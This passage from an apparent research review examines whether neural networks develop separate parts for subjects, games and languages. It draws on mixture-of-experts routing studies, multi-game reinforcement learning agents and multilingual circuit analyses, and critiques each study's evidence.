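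The other choice is to average over a whole area. Suppose a general expert has a weight of 0.2 on every biology question, and each of ten specialists has a weight of 0.5 on a different tenth of the questions and none on the rest. Each specialist averages 0.05, so the general expert ranks first, even though a specialist has a higher weight on every question. Averaging favours experts that are moderately useful everywhere, and it can easily hide specialists in an area that combines anatomy, virology and nutrition.

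The researchers repeated the search for committees on ordinary web text in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and again found one to four experts with a large share of the weight. This resolves the concern about multiple-choice questions, but they grouped the texts by language, so the check provides little evidence about subjects. The committee's membership also depends on the number of experts per token. When they changed this number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

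They also switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time. When they did this in each of the three layers they highlighted, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They did not switch off other experts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing other heavily used experts would do as much damage.

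0.87 is therefore probably too high for whole texts, but the sharing is real. Wang, Bhagia and Min averaged routing over all the tokens of web documents in 24 subject categories. In their standard model, most pairs of categories had a cosine similarity above 0.6.

### Experts for small operations

An average over a subject hides what an expert does on the tokens it affects most. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked at those tokens in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measuring an expert's effect on a token as the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight. For each of several hundred experts, they gave a language model the 20 passages with the largest effects and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. To test each description, another language model used it to pick out new passages where the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of a perfect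 1.

| Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Continues chemical and biological terms after endings such as "-amine" |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Completes phrases after "and" or "or", as in "boots and the like" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal documents |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics |
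| Qwen3, layer 44 | Fills in the provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

A few of these experts resemble subject specialists, but Herbst and colleagues concluded that most experts carry out fine-grained tasks. The expert that works only on LaTeX, for example, closes brackets rather than doing mathematics. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by breaking experts' contributions down into features. It identifies experts that deal mainly with code for the visible part of web pages, not with code in general.

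To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, one expert should become active at "the" and promote "room" in the sentence "We need to address the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word, and often the largest. The router consistently selected the expert for its own sentences, but did not select it 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. The evidence is the difference between these two results. The 80% figure is weak evidence by itself, because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts and would leave out an expert chosen at random 87.5% of the time.

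The researchers also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. Experts in late layers looked much more specialized with 5,000 groups than with 10. Some of that gap is automatic, because merging groups can hide differences from the average but can't create them. The descriptions are better evidence, but they cover only the 20 passages where an expert is most active, so an expert with a clear role there may do many other things on the rest.

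### Subject-specific neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the search for subject specialists used the wrong unit. They looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models, using texts in nine groups: writing and multiple-choice questions in chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and writing alone for code. They scored neuron i in an expert by the total size of its contributions to the layer's output:

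Iᵢ = |wᵢ| √Σ(p aᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the expert's routing weight, wᵢ is the neuron's set of output weights, and the sum runs over all tokens in the group. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

Two separate samples of text from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. (These are shares of one set, which are higher than Jaccard overlaps. A share of 24% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14.) When the researchers used only the tokens common to all groups, at least 74% of the gap remained, so vocabulary explains only a little of it.

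This helps reconcile the other findings. A typical expert contains neurons for several subjects, so its routing can look unspecialized, but the mixture is uneven. For any one group, between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that group alone. Those experts' share of the routing was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that group's texts than for others.

Zhou and colleagues then removed the top 10% of neurons for one group at a time. Removing the code neurons lowered scores on two programming tests from between 29% and 98% to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing either set of mathematics neurons lowered scores on school word problems to about 1% or less. Removing the same number of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

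The selected neurons are clearly necessary for their subjects, but it is less certain that they are specific to those subjects, because the researchers tested each damaged model only on the matching subject. A double dissociation would require removing the code neurons and finding that the model can still do mathematics. It might not be able to, since each set includes neurons that other groups also use. Scores collapsed completely on tests where the model had to write a program or a worked solution, while several models kept much of their ability on multiple-choice tests. General damage to the ability to write would produce the same pattern.

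### Training experts to divide by subject

A model can divide its experts by subject if training encourages it to. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this without subject labels, using the fact that the tokens in one document usually share a topic. Their method, EMO, changes the routing in three steps:

1. The router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document.
2. It keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
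3. Each token chooses its eight experts from that pool.

They drew d at random for each document, from eight to all 127 routed experts, so that the finished model would work with subsets of any size. They trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens.

After training, the researchers chose the most relevant experts for each subject in MMLU and a harder version of it, and deleted the others. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. The standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU before any experts were deleted, and guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 10 points is more than half of its advantage over guessing.

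When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles. EMO's groups corresponded to topics such as health, news reporting and US politics.

The full models performed about equally, although EMO was slightly behind on four of the five sets of tests.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
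| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Li and colleagues instead used subject labels, adding a loss that falls as the average routing for different subjects becomes more distinct. They trained models on English, Chinese and mathematical text. In their largest model, with 15 billion parameters, the average score on seven tests rose from 35.6 to 36.3 with three labels and to 36.7 with 49 finer topics. In the smallest model, three labels made the score slightly worse. Shuffling the router's assignments in one layer generally hurt the models trained with this loss more, so their experts were less interchangeable. The gains are small, but they suggest that dividing experts by subject need not reduce performance.

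The most direct way to get subject experts is to train them separately. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) did this with a method they call BAR. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary MLP blocks, trained a separate expert for each of mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and kept the original blocks as a fifth expert. They combined all five in one model, averaged the attention layers, which had changed during training, and trained a new router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

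| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| With only that domain's expert added | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
| BAR, with all the experts | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Joint retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining, also repeating an earlier stage on large domain datasets | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

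The combined model kept almost all of what each expert had learned. It averaged 49.1 over seven categories, including chat, knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.8 and 50.5 for the two kinds of joint retraining. The comparison favours BAR in one respect, because the jointly trained models had a single set of MLP blocks and therefore far fewer parameters. Training the experts separately may also give up some positive transfer. The model from the more thorough joint training scored almost ten points higher on code than the code expert, although it also started from an earlier version of the model.

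These experts still depended on the rest of the network. Earlier work had frozen everything outside the experts while training them, but Morrison and colleagues found that this significantly hurt performance after pre-training, so they had to let the attention layers change during reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek-V4's separately trained specialists, these experts built on a model that could already handle language.

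### Diversity and the number of specialists

Dividing experts by subject reduces performance little or not at all, yet ordinary training does not produce this division. This counts against the simple claim that diverse training data produces a specialist for each subject. The standard models had diverse text, dozens of separate experts per layer and a router, and they still used many of the same experts for most subjects. EMO, which did divide its experts by subject, was trained on the same data as the standard model and differed only in its routing rule.

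If the two arrangements differ this little in how well they predict text, training only weakly favors either one, and a detail such as the number of documents used for load balancing may determine which one develops. Heavy sharing in a standard model is then not evidence that different subjects need the same computations.

The designer fixes the number of experts in advance, so it can't be used to measure how the number of separately learned parts grows with the number of tasks. Counting neurons gives a rough indication. In Zhou and colleagues' models, 28% to 40% of the neurons selected for a group of texts were selected for none of the other eight groups, so adding a ninth group to the other eight would increase the total by about a third of the number selected for one group. This probably overestimates the number of new separately learned parts, since two samples from the same group already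 differed in 26% to 42% of their neurons.

The roles that Herbst and colleagues describe suggest that the number of narrow operations matters more than the number of subjects. An expert that closes brackets can serve physics as well as mathematics, so a new subject with familiar notation would not need another such expert. Experts that mostly supply facts, such as the one for Iranian districts, matter little to the case for a learned optimizer. No one has yet measured how the number of narrow operations in these models grows as training becomes more diverse.

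## Agents trained on many games

Tasks are easier to tell apart in video games than in ordinary text, because each game has its own rules, graphics and score. Researchers can therefore compare one agent (a network that chooses actions) trained on many games with separate agents each trained on one game.

Games are a hard test for a single network because the same button may do different things in different games, and a strategy that works in one game may fail in another. But some games require some of the same steps. In both Pong and Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, so one part of the network could find the ball in both games.

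### When one game dominates training

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A common method changes the parameters in proportion to

(G − v) ∇log π

where G is the return the agent received, v is the return the network had predicted, and π is the probability it gave to the action it took. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely.

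The size of this update depends on the scale of the game's scores. Suppose returns are around 10 in game A and around 10,000 in game B, and in each game the agent finds an action that earns 20% more than predicted. G − v is then 2 in game A and 2,000 in game B. The two discoveries are equally good, but the second changes the network 1,000 times as much. Game B would dominate the training even if the two games' gradients did not conflict.

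An older remedy was to clip every reward to a small range. An agent trained this way has little reason to prefer a reward of 500 points to one of 10, so it learns to collect rewards often instead of maximizing its score. Even with clipping, games with frequent rewards produce larger returns than games with rare ones.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, kept a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game. The network predicts a normalized return n, which corresponds to an actual return of v = σn + μ. The update is proportional to (G − v)/σ, where G is the target return. If σ is 2 in game A and 2,000 in game B, an error of 2 in game A and an error of 2,000 in game B both make this factor 1.

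As the agent improves, μ and σ change, which would shift all the network's predictions. PopArt cancels the shift by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the layer that produces n:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w  and  b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The primes mark the new values. If σ doubles and μ stays the same, the weights and the bias halve, and v does not change.

Real games differ as much as in the example. The running average exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never went above 15 in Bowling. Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games and scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Without clipping, the median score was 0.3% with ordinary updates and 107.0% with PopArt. With clipping, the medians were 59.7% and 110.7%, respectively. A version with a separate return prediction for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. Most of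 the apparent incompatibility between the games was therefore a problem with the training, since the network that failed on at least half of them was almost the same as the one that succeeded.

### Imitating single-game experts

An earlier method used distillation to avoid the problem of scale. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained an expert network for each of eight Atari games, converted the experts' predicted returns into action probabilities, and trained one student network to match those probabilities. The student had the same architecture as a single expert.

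| Game | Student's average score, as a share of the expert's | Student's best score, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288% | 108% |
| Breakout | 127% | 98% |
| Enduro | 109% | 85% |
| Boxing | 94% | 93% |
| Pong | 78% | 93% |
| Space Invaders | 68% | 64% |
| Crazy Climber | 59% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 24% |

Parisotto and colleagues describe the student network as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which is generous for Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. Its score on Atlantis, 288% of the expert's, is mostly due to the expert's unstable scores. All eight games fit into a network the size of one expert, but each expert may have had spare capacity.

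Their transfer experiments are better evidence of sharing. They trained a larger student on 13 games, then used its weights to start learning new games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, this network scored 216, compared with 29 for a network that started from random weights. The researchers suggest that it reused what it had learned about detecting the ball in Pong, though they did not examine its internal computation to check. On Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set, the pre-trained network learned more slowly and scored 23 after 10 million frames, compared with 34 for the network that started from random weights.

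Distral (2017) trained a separate network for each task, along with a shared policy distilled from all of those networks. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato, both from 2022, learned from recorded play, much of it by agents that had each trained on a single task. Their success at imitating this play does not show whether one network could have discovered the same skills while learning all the games at once.

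### ScaleZero: one agent on 26 Atari games

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained the agent ScaleZero on 26 Atari games without any expert to imitate. They built it from UniZero, an agent that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses a tree search over those predictions to look ahead. The search algorithm is hand-written, so its use in all 26 games is not evidence that diverse training produces search.

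| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 UniZero agents, one per game | 0.38 | 0.21 | 44 million each, 1.1 billion in total |
| One UniZero agent for all the games | 0.31 | 0.16 | 160 million |
| One ScaleZero agent for all the games | 0.39 | 0.16 | 366 million |

A score of 1 is human level. These scores are far below the PopArt agent's because ScaleZero had, by Pu and colleagues' estimate, only about 0.2% as much gameplay experience.

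ScaleZero's mean was only 0.01 higher than that of the 26 separate agents, and its median was lower. The researchers attribute the lower median to a few games that require difficult exploration or have unusual mechanics. On 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk, ScaleZero instead had the lower mean (770 against 787) and the higher median (887 against 875). Overall, ScaleZero performed about as well as the separate agents with a third of their combined parameters.

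In Pu and colleagues' trials on eight games, an ordinary agent trained jointly on all of them mastered Pong, but its scores on Seaquest rose and then collapsed while a growing share of its neurons became inactive. Giving the network a label for the current game helped little in the long run, and a new image encoder made no significant difference. A method for correcting conflicting gradients gave inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower. The largest and most consistent gain came from replacing the MLP blocks with mixture-of-experts layers, each with one shared expert and eight others from which a router picks one per token. The final agent combined these layers with the new encoder, a different way of normalizing its internal state, and separate output layers for each game.

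With the experts, the main body of the network had 4.5 times as many parameters as in the joint UniZero agent, although about the same number were active at a time. The improvement could therefore come from the extra capacity as well as from keeping the games apart.

Pu and colleagues also examined routing in an eight-game version and found that each game came to rely on fewer experts during training. Gradient conflict was concentrated in the shared expert, with almost none in the others. Two games that use different experts cannot conflict in either one, so the low conflict does not mean that the games required similar changes to those experts. The network seems to combine a shared part with specialized ones. The 26-game agent could not have a separate expert for every game, because each layer had only eight to choose from.

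### Playing unseen games

A general agent should also be able to play games it has never trained on. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of the language model Gemini, mainly on recordings of people playing, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The training covered ten environments, including commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

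The researchers then tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, it beat SIMA 1 by more than 10%. People playing for the first time succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons with people, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

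Training on games was necessary for this kind of control. Without it, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and a larger one on 7.0%. But the results do not show that the variety of games mattered, because SIMA 1 was also trained on many games, and SIMA 2 differed from it in starting model, data and use of reinforcement learning. A version of SIMA 2 trained on a single game would be a more useful comparison.

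Like many of the training games, ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting, building and using menus, so reused parts of the network could explain some of the transfer. Gemini's general knowledge is another likely source, especially for Minecraft, which people have written about at length.

Game training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. It scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 20% lower on science questions and 8% lower on coding, even though the researchers had mixed Gemini's pre-training data into the fine-tuning to protect these abilities. Losing a fifth of the science score is substantial negative transfer, although the researchers call the losses modest.

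### From games to mathematics

Other researchers have found transfer in the opposite direction. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker), and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game. The training included no mathematics problems.

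A Qwen base model (one with no fine-tuning after pre-training) with 4 billion parameters improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Models that had already been fine-tuned gained much less. A Llama model rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained to reason from 60.4% to 61.8%.

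Training on Kuhn poker alone gave most of the benefit. It brought the Qwen model to 43.4%, so the other two games added about one point. This is weak support for the idea that diversity produces general abilities, although three small games offer little diversity.

The researchers also compared the multi-game model with specialists, each trained on one game for the same number of steps. The table gives win rates against a Gemini model. For the unseen games, the specialist column shows the best of the three specialists.

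| Game | Base model | Specialist | Multi-game model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 56.6% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Negotiation | 15.6% | 39.1% | 33.2% |
| Snake (unseen) | 7.8% | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice (unseen) | 0.2% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception (unseen) | 49.6% | 82.8% | 84.0% |

The multi-game model did slightly better than every specialist on the unseen games, but worse than the specialists on two of the three games it had trained on. Some of the improvement over the base model probably came from learning to take part in a game at all. Random moves won more often than the base model at tic-tac-toe (24.5%) and Kuhn poker (31.3%). In Pig Dice, training on any one of the three games raised the win rate from almost zero to at least 97.6%, the score of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

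The same doubt applies to mathematics, because a base model may improve just by learning to reason at length and state an answer clearly. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that training against a fixed opponent helped less and training against random moves failed. They also had another language model classify the written reasoning. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Some habits of reasoning may therefore carry over more easily than others, though different parts of the network could still be producing similar written steps.

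### Looking inside a multi-task agent

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of two small navigation agents their skills use, which scores alone do not show. One agent moved around a grid to collect objects of a given colour. The other steered a simulated underwater vehicle towards a given species, which the simulator showed as a coloured square. For both agents, a label in the input specified the target.

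For each target, the researchers froze the network's weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. The masks minimized

L = E[(Q − Q_masked)²] + λ Σσ(lᵢ)

Here Q is the original network's estimate of the return from an action, and Q_masked is the estimate after masking. Weight i stays if σ(lᵢ), now a number between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. The first term keeps the estimates accurate, and the second removes weights that contribute little. A larger λ removes more weights.

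| | Grid | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.8% | 33.4% |
| Remaining weights shared by all tasks | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Remaining weights specific to a task | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Share of the task-specific weights attached to the task label | 81% | 85% |

This overlap is much higher than chance. Four masks that each kept a random 90% of the weights would share only about 66% of the weights kept by at least one of them. The pattern is consistent with a general procedure, in which the network navigates the same way for every task and the label specifies the target.

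However, the tasks are so similar that we would expect the network to share computation between them. Going to a red object and going to a blue one require the same movements and the same way of interpreting the surroundings. They hardly count as separate instances in the toy model of learned optimization, because they do not need distinct policies. The tasks also use the same inputs and outputs, which favoured sharing in Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic networks.

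Another weakness of the underwater result is that the full network had learned a poor policy, which performed about equally well whatever the target. A network that does much the same thing for every task will have similar masks. The masks also preserve the network's estimates, including any that don't affect its choice of action. In the grid, most sub-networks did best on their own target, but the one for blue objects was less reliable. The researchers left it to future work to remove the label's connections from the full network and see which tasks suffer.

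A more informative test would apply this method to tasks as different as navigation, combat and crafting, including pairs with no obvious step in common. Liu, Laux and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the internal mechanisms of multi-task agents that receive a task label. Other researchers have found planning inside networks trained on a single puzzle game, but that work does not show whether an agent would use one planner for several games. To measure how fast the number of parts grows with the number of games, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents on, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 40 games and compare how many parts each agent uses.

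## Shared and language-specific circuitry in multilingual models

It is easier to tell why a network uses separate parts for different languages than for different video games. Two games usually differ both in what the player sees and in what the player has to do, and either difference could be the reason. A translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word, and many languages require the same grammatical step, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Languages are also easier to count than the tasks in ordinary text, and linguists have measured how similar languages are to one another.

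Anthropic has asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side, or whether one core serves every language. If each language had its own machinery, the number of parts would grow in proportion to the number of languages. A network might instead use English as a pivot, converting every input into something close to English, processing it, and converting the result back. A third possibility is that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that isn't specific to any language.

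Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that the middle layers of language models predicted English words before later layers predicted words in the target language. Later papers interpret this finding differently. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) treats it as evidence that models use English as a pivot language, while *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) treats it as evidence that their representations are multilingual but closest to English.

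### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features behind each answer with the method they had used for addition.

1. Early features identify the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. Each language has its own.
2. Other features represent the meaning of the words. The model joins the pieces of the French word "contraire" ("opposite") and activates features that also respond to other languages. On "small", "petit" or "小", features for small size become active.
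3. In the middle layers, antonym features work with the features for small size to activate features for largeness. All three languages share most of this step.
4. The features for largeness combine with the language features to produce the right word in the right language.

Of 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. The model therefore relied on the common features to different degrees in different languages.

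The researchers then swapped one ingredient at a time.

| Ingredient replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Antonym features, with synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Features for small size, with features for heat from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language features, with those of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

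The first two swaps are good evidence of sharing, because features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Their method also can't trace how the antonym features change where attention heads attend, which is an important link.

The shared features for largeness were still connected more strongly to English words than to words in other languages, and the model relied more on language-specific features for those languages. The middle of the model seems to be multilingual, with English as the default output.

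In a broader check, the researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in a paragraph and those active in its translation, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the early and late layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap rises with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer than the first. The model may therefore need some context to form a common representation, in which case experiments on single short sentences would underestimate sharing.

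### Early, middle and late layers

Claude's training data contains a great deal of English, so Claude alone cannot show whether a common middle depends on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which are substitute networks that reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret. They scored how multilingual each feature was:

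H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one equally active in only two scores 0.43, and one active only in Arabic scores 0.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern held for every mixture of languages and also appeared in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. In a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Models can therefore share features across languages in their middle layers without English as a pivot, although a large proportion of English in the training data can pull the other languages' features towards it.

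The late layers contained a few features that were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made words in the second language much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. Fine-tuning a model on Arabic, Chinese or German also changed the late layers most. The models did worse on Arabic partly because their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble.

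Harrasse and colleagues call the sharing in the middle layers an architectural property, but their experiments support the narrower claim that it does not depend on English. A four-layer model trained on simple stories had similar scores in every layer, so a distinct shared middle seems to require more depth.

### Two studies of grammar

Two studies from August 2026 tested whether models also use the same circuits for grammar across languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) examined subject–verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families. In the cases tested, the verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages. It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third person singular, as in "she speaks".

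The researchers paired prompts that differed only in the pronoun and the verb form it requires. In Spanish, "yo" ("I") takes "como" ("eat") and "tú" ("you") takes "comes". They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt's run into the other's. Suppose the model scores "comes" 4 points above "como" after "tú", and 2 points below it after "yo". If copying a head's output from the "tú" run into the "yo" run changes the difference from −2 to 1, it restores 3 of the 6 points, so the head's score is 0.5.

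These scores show which heads matter in each language. Among languages with verb agreement, the average correlation between two languages' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the same heads mattered in the same proportions. A second, broader measure also covered languages without agreement. On that measure, two languages with agreement were much more similar to each other than either was to a language without it.

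English belongs to both groups because its verbs change form for agreement only in some cases. In all six models, its map resembled those of the languages with agreement more closely when the English verb had to change. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether languages perform the same operation, rather than on which languages they are. Part of the shift could be an artefact, since a head has less to restore when the verb form stays the same, and a weaker signal would lower the correlation.

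Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages also divided their attention similarly in both between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. The comparison used only these three categories, and most of the attention went to the rest of the prompt, so the high score is weaker evidence than it seems.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for shared directions instead of shared heads. They studied 15 languages, four models and three constructions, though not every language has every construction:

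- number agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are";
- matching a pronoun to a name, as in "Mary lied because she";
- questions inside sentences, as in "I know what she saw", where "saw" needs no object because "what" already supplies it.

For each construction, they trained a direction a, of length 1, that controls the answer in one language. They then replaced the part of the model's state b that lies along a with the matching part of the state s from a contrasting sentence:

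b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

If a = (1, 0), b = (2, 5) and s = (−1, 7), the new state is (−1, 5), so only the first number of b changes. If this turns "is" into "are" in English, the researchers can try the same direction in Italian without retraining it.

Directions found in one language changed the models' answers in other languages significantly more than the controls did, including a control that applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, but language families alone explained little of the pattern. Transfer to and from a language tended to be strongest when that language was most similar to the rest, although this result is based on 7 to 13 languages per construction. Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more across languages because they have fewer parameters, but size made no significant difference among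 these models, which had 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

### Where the two studies differ

Gidi and colleagues stress that sharing depends on the operation, and they found sharing across the languages with agreement, not only between close relatives. Boguraev and colleagues stress that sharing depends on how similar the languages are overall. Part of the difference comes from the choice of languages. Boguraev and colleagues tested each construction only in languages that have it, so their results show that sharing varies among languages that all need the operation, but not what happens when a language doesn't need it.

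The studies also measured different things, since the same head can carry different information in two languages. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found this when they traced how a model completes a sentence with the right name in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They recorded both the components in each circuit and the signals passed between them. The four languages used the same components, but many of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.83 for grammatical distance, though this rests on only six language pairs.

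When Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by similarity, however, the circuits divided mainly by the order of the names in the sentence and only secondarily by language. Reordering the names within one language can therefore change a circuit more than translating the sentence does, so counting parts by language could miss much of the variation.

### Parts that favour one language

Several studies cited by Gidi and colleagues have identified neurons that appear to be specific to one language. Gidi and colleagues also note that interventions developed for one language do not work equally well in others. If removing such neurons damaged one language, that would show that the model needs them to process that language, but not that the language has its own machinery for meaning or grammar, because removing the late-layer features that select French words would also damage French. Single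 neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In the networks Saha and colleagues studied, modules were visible only as directions across many neurons.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, fine-tuned six models on English, Chinese and French. They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its gradient by its value, and separated weights that mattered in all three languages from those that mattered especially in one. They then removed the top 1% of each group by setting those weights to zero.

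Removing the common weights destroyed the models' ability to predict text, while removing the weights for one language left the models working. In one Qwen model, removing the common weights raised perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than guessing at random from the vocabulary.

The evidence that these weights are specific to one language is indirect. Cui and colleagues used the models' internal states to predict brain scans of people listening to a story in their native language. Removing a language's weights weakened the predictions most for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French weights also weakened predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers. These results do not measure how much of the language the model itself lost. Removing the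 common weights had a catastrophic effect, but this is weak evidence that grammar or meaning is shared, since those weights may handle basic processing that any text requires.

### Experts that favour Hebrew or English

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to look for language specialists. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, compared routing on Hebrew texts and their English translations in two models with 128 routed experts per layer. They scored each expert as

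(h − e)/(h + e)

where h and e are its average routing probabilities on Hebrew and English. They counted an expert as favouring a language if the score was more than 0.1 from zero, which requires a probability about 22% higher for that language. They then continued training the models on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English.

| Model | Favour Hebrew | Favour English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
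| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after more pre-training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after more pre-training | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Nemotron, after fine-tuning only | 2 | 3 | 123 |

Further training on Hebrew reduced the number of experts specialized for Hebrew. In the original models, the last layers sent Hebrew tokens to a narrow group of experts, and the further training spread them more widely. Separate routing may therefore result partly from too little training data in a language. But the training also included a load-balancing loss, which probably caused part of the change, since the routing stayed closer to the original without it.

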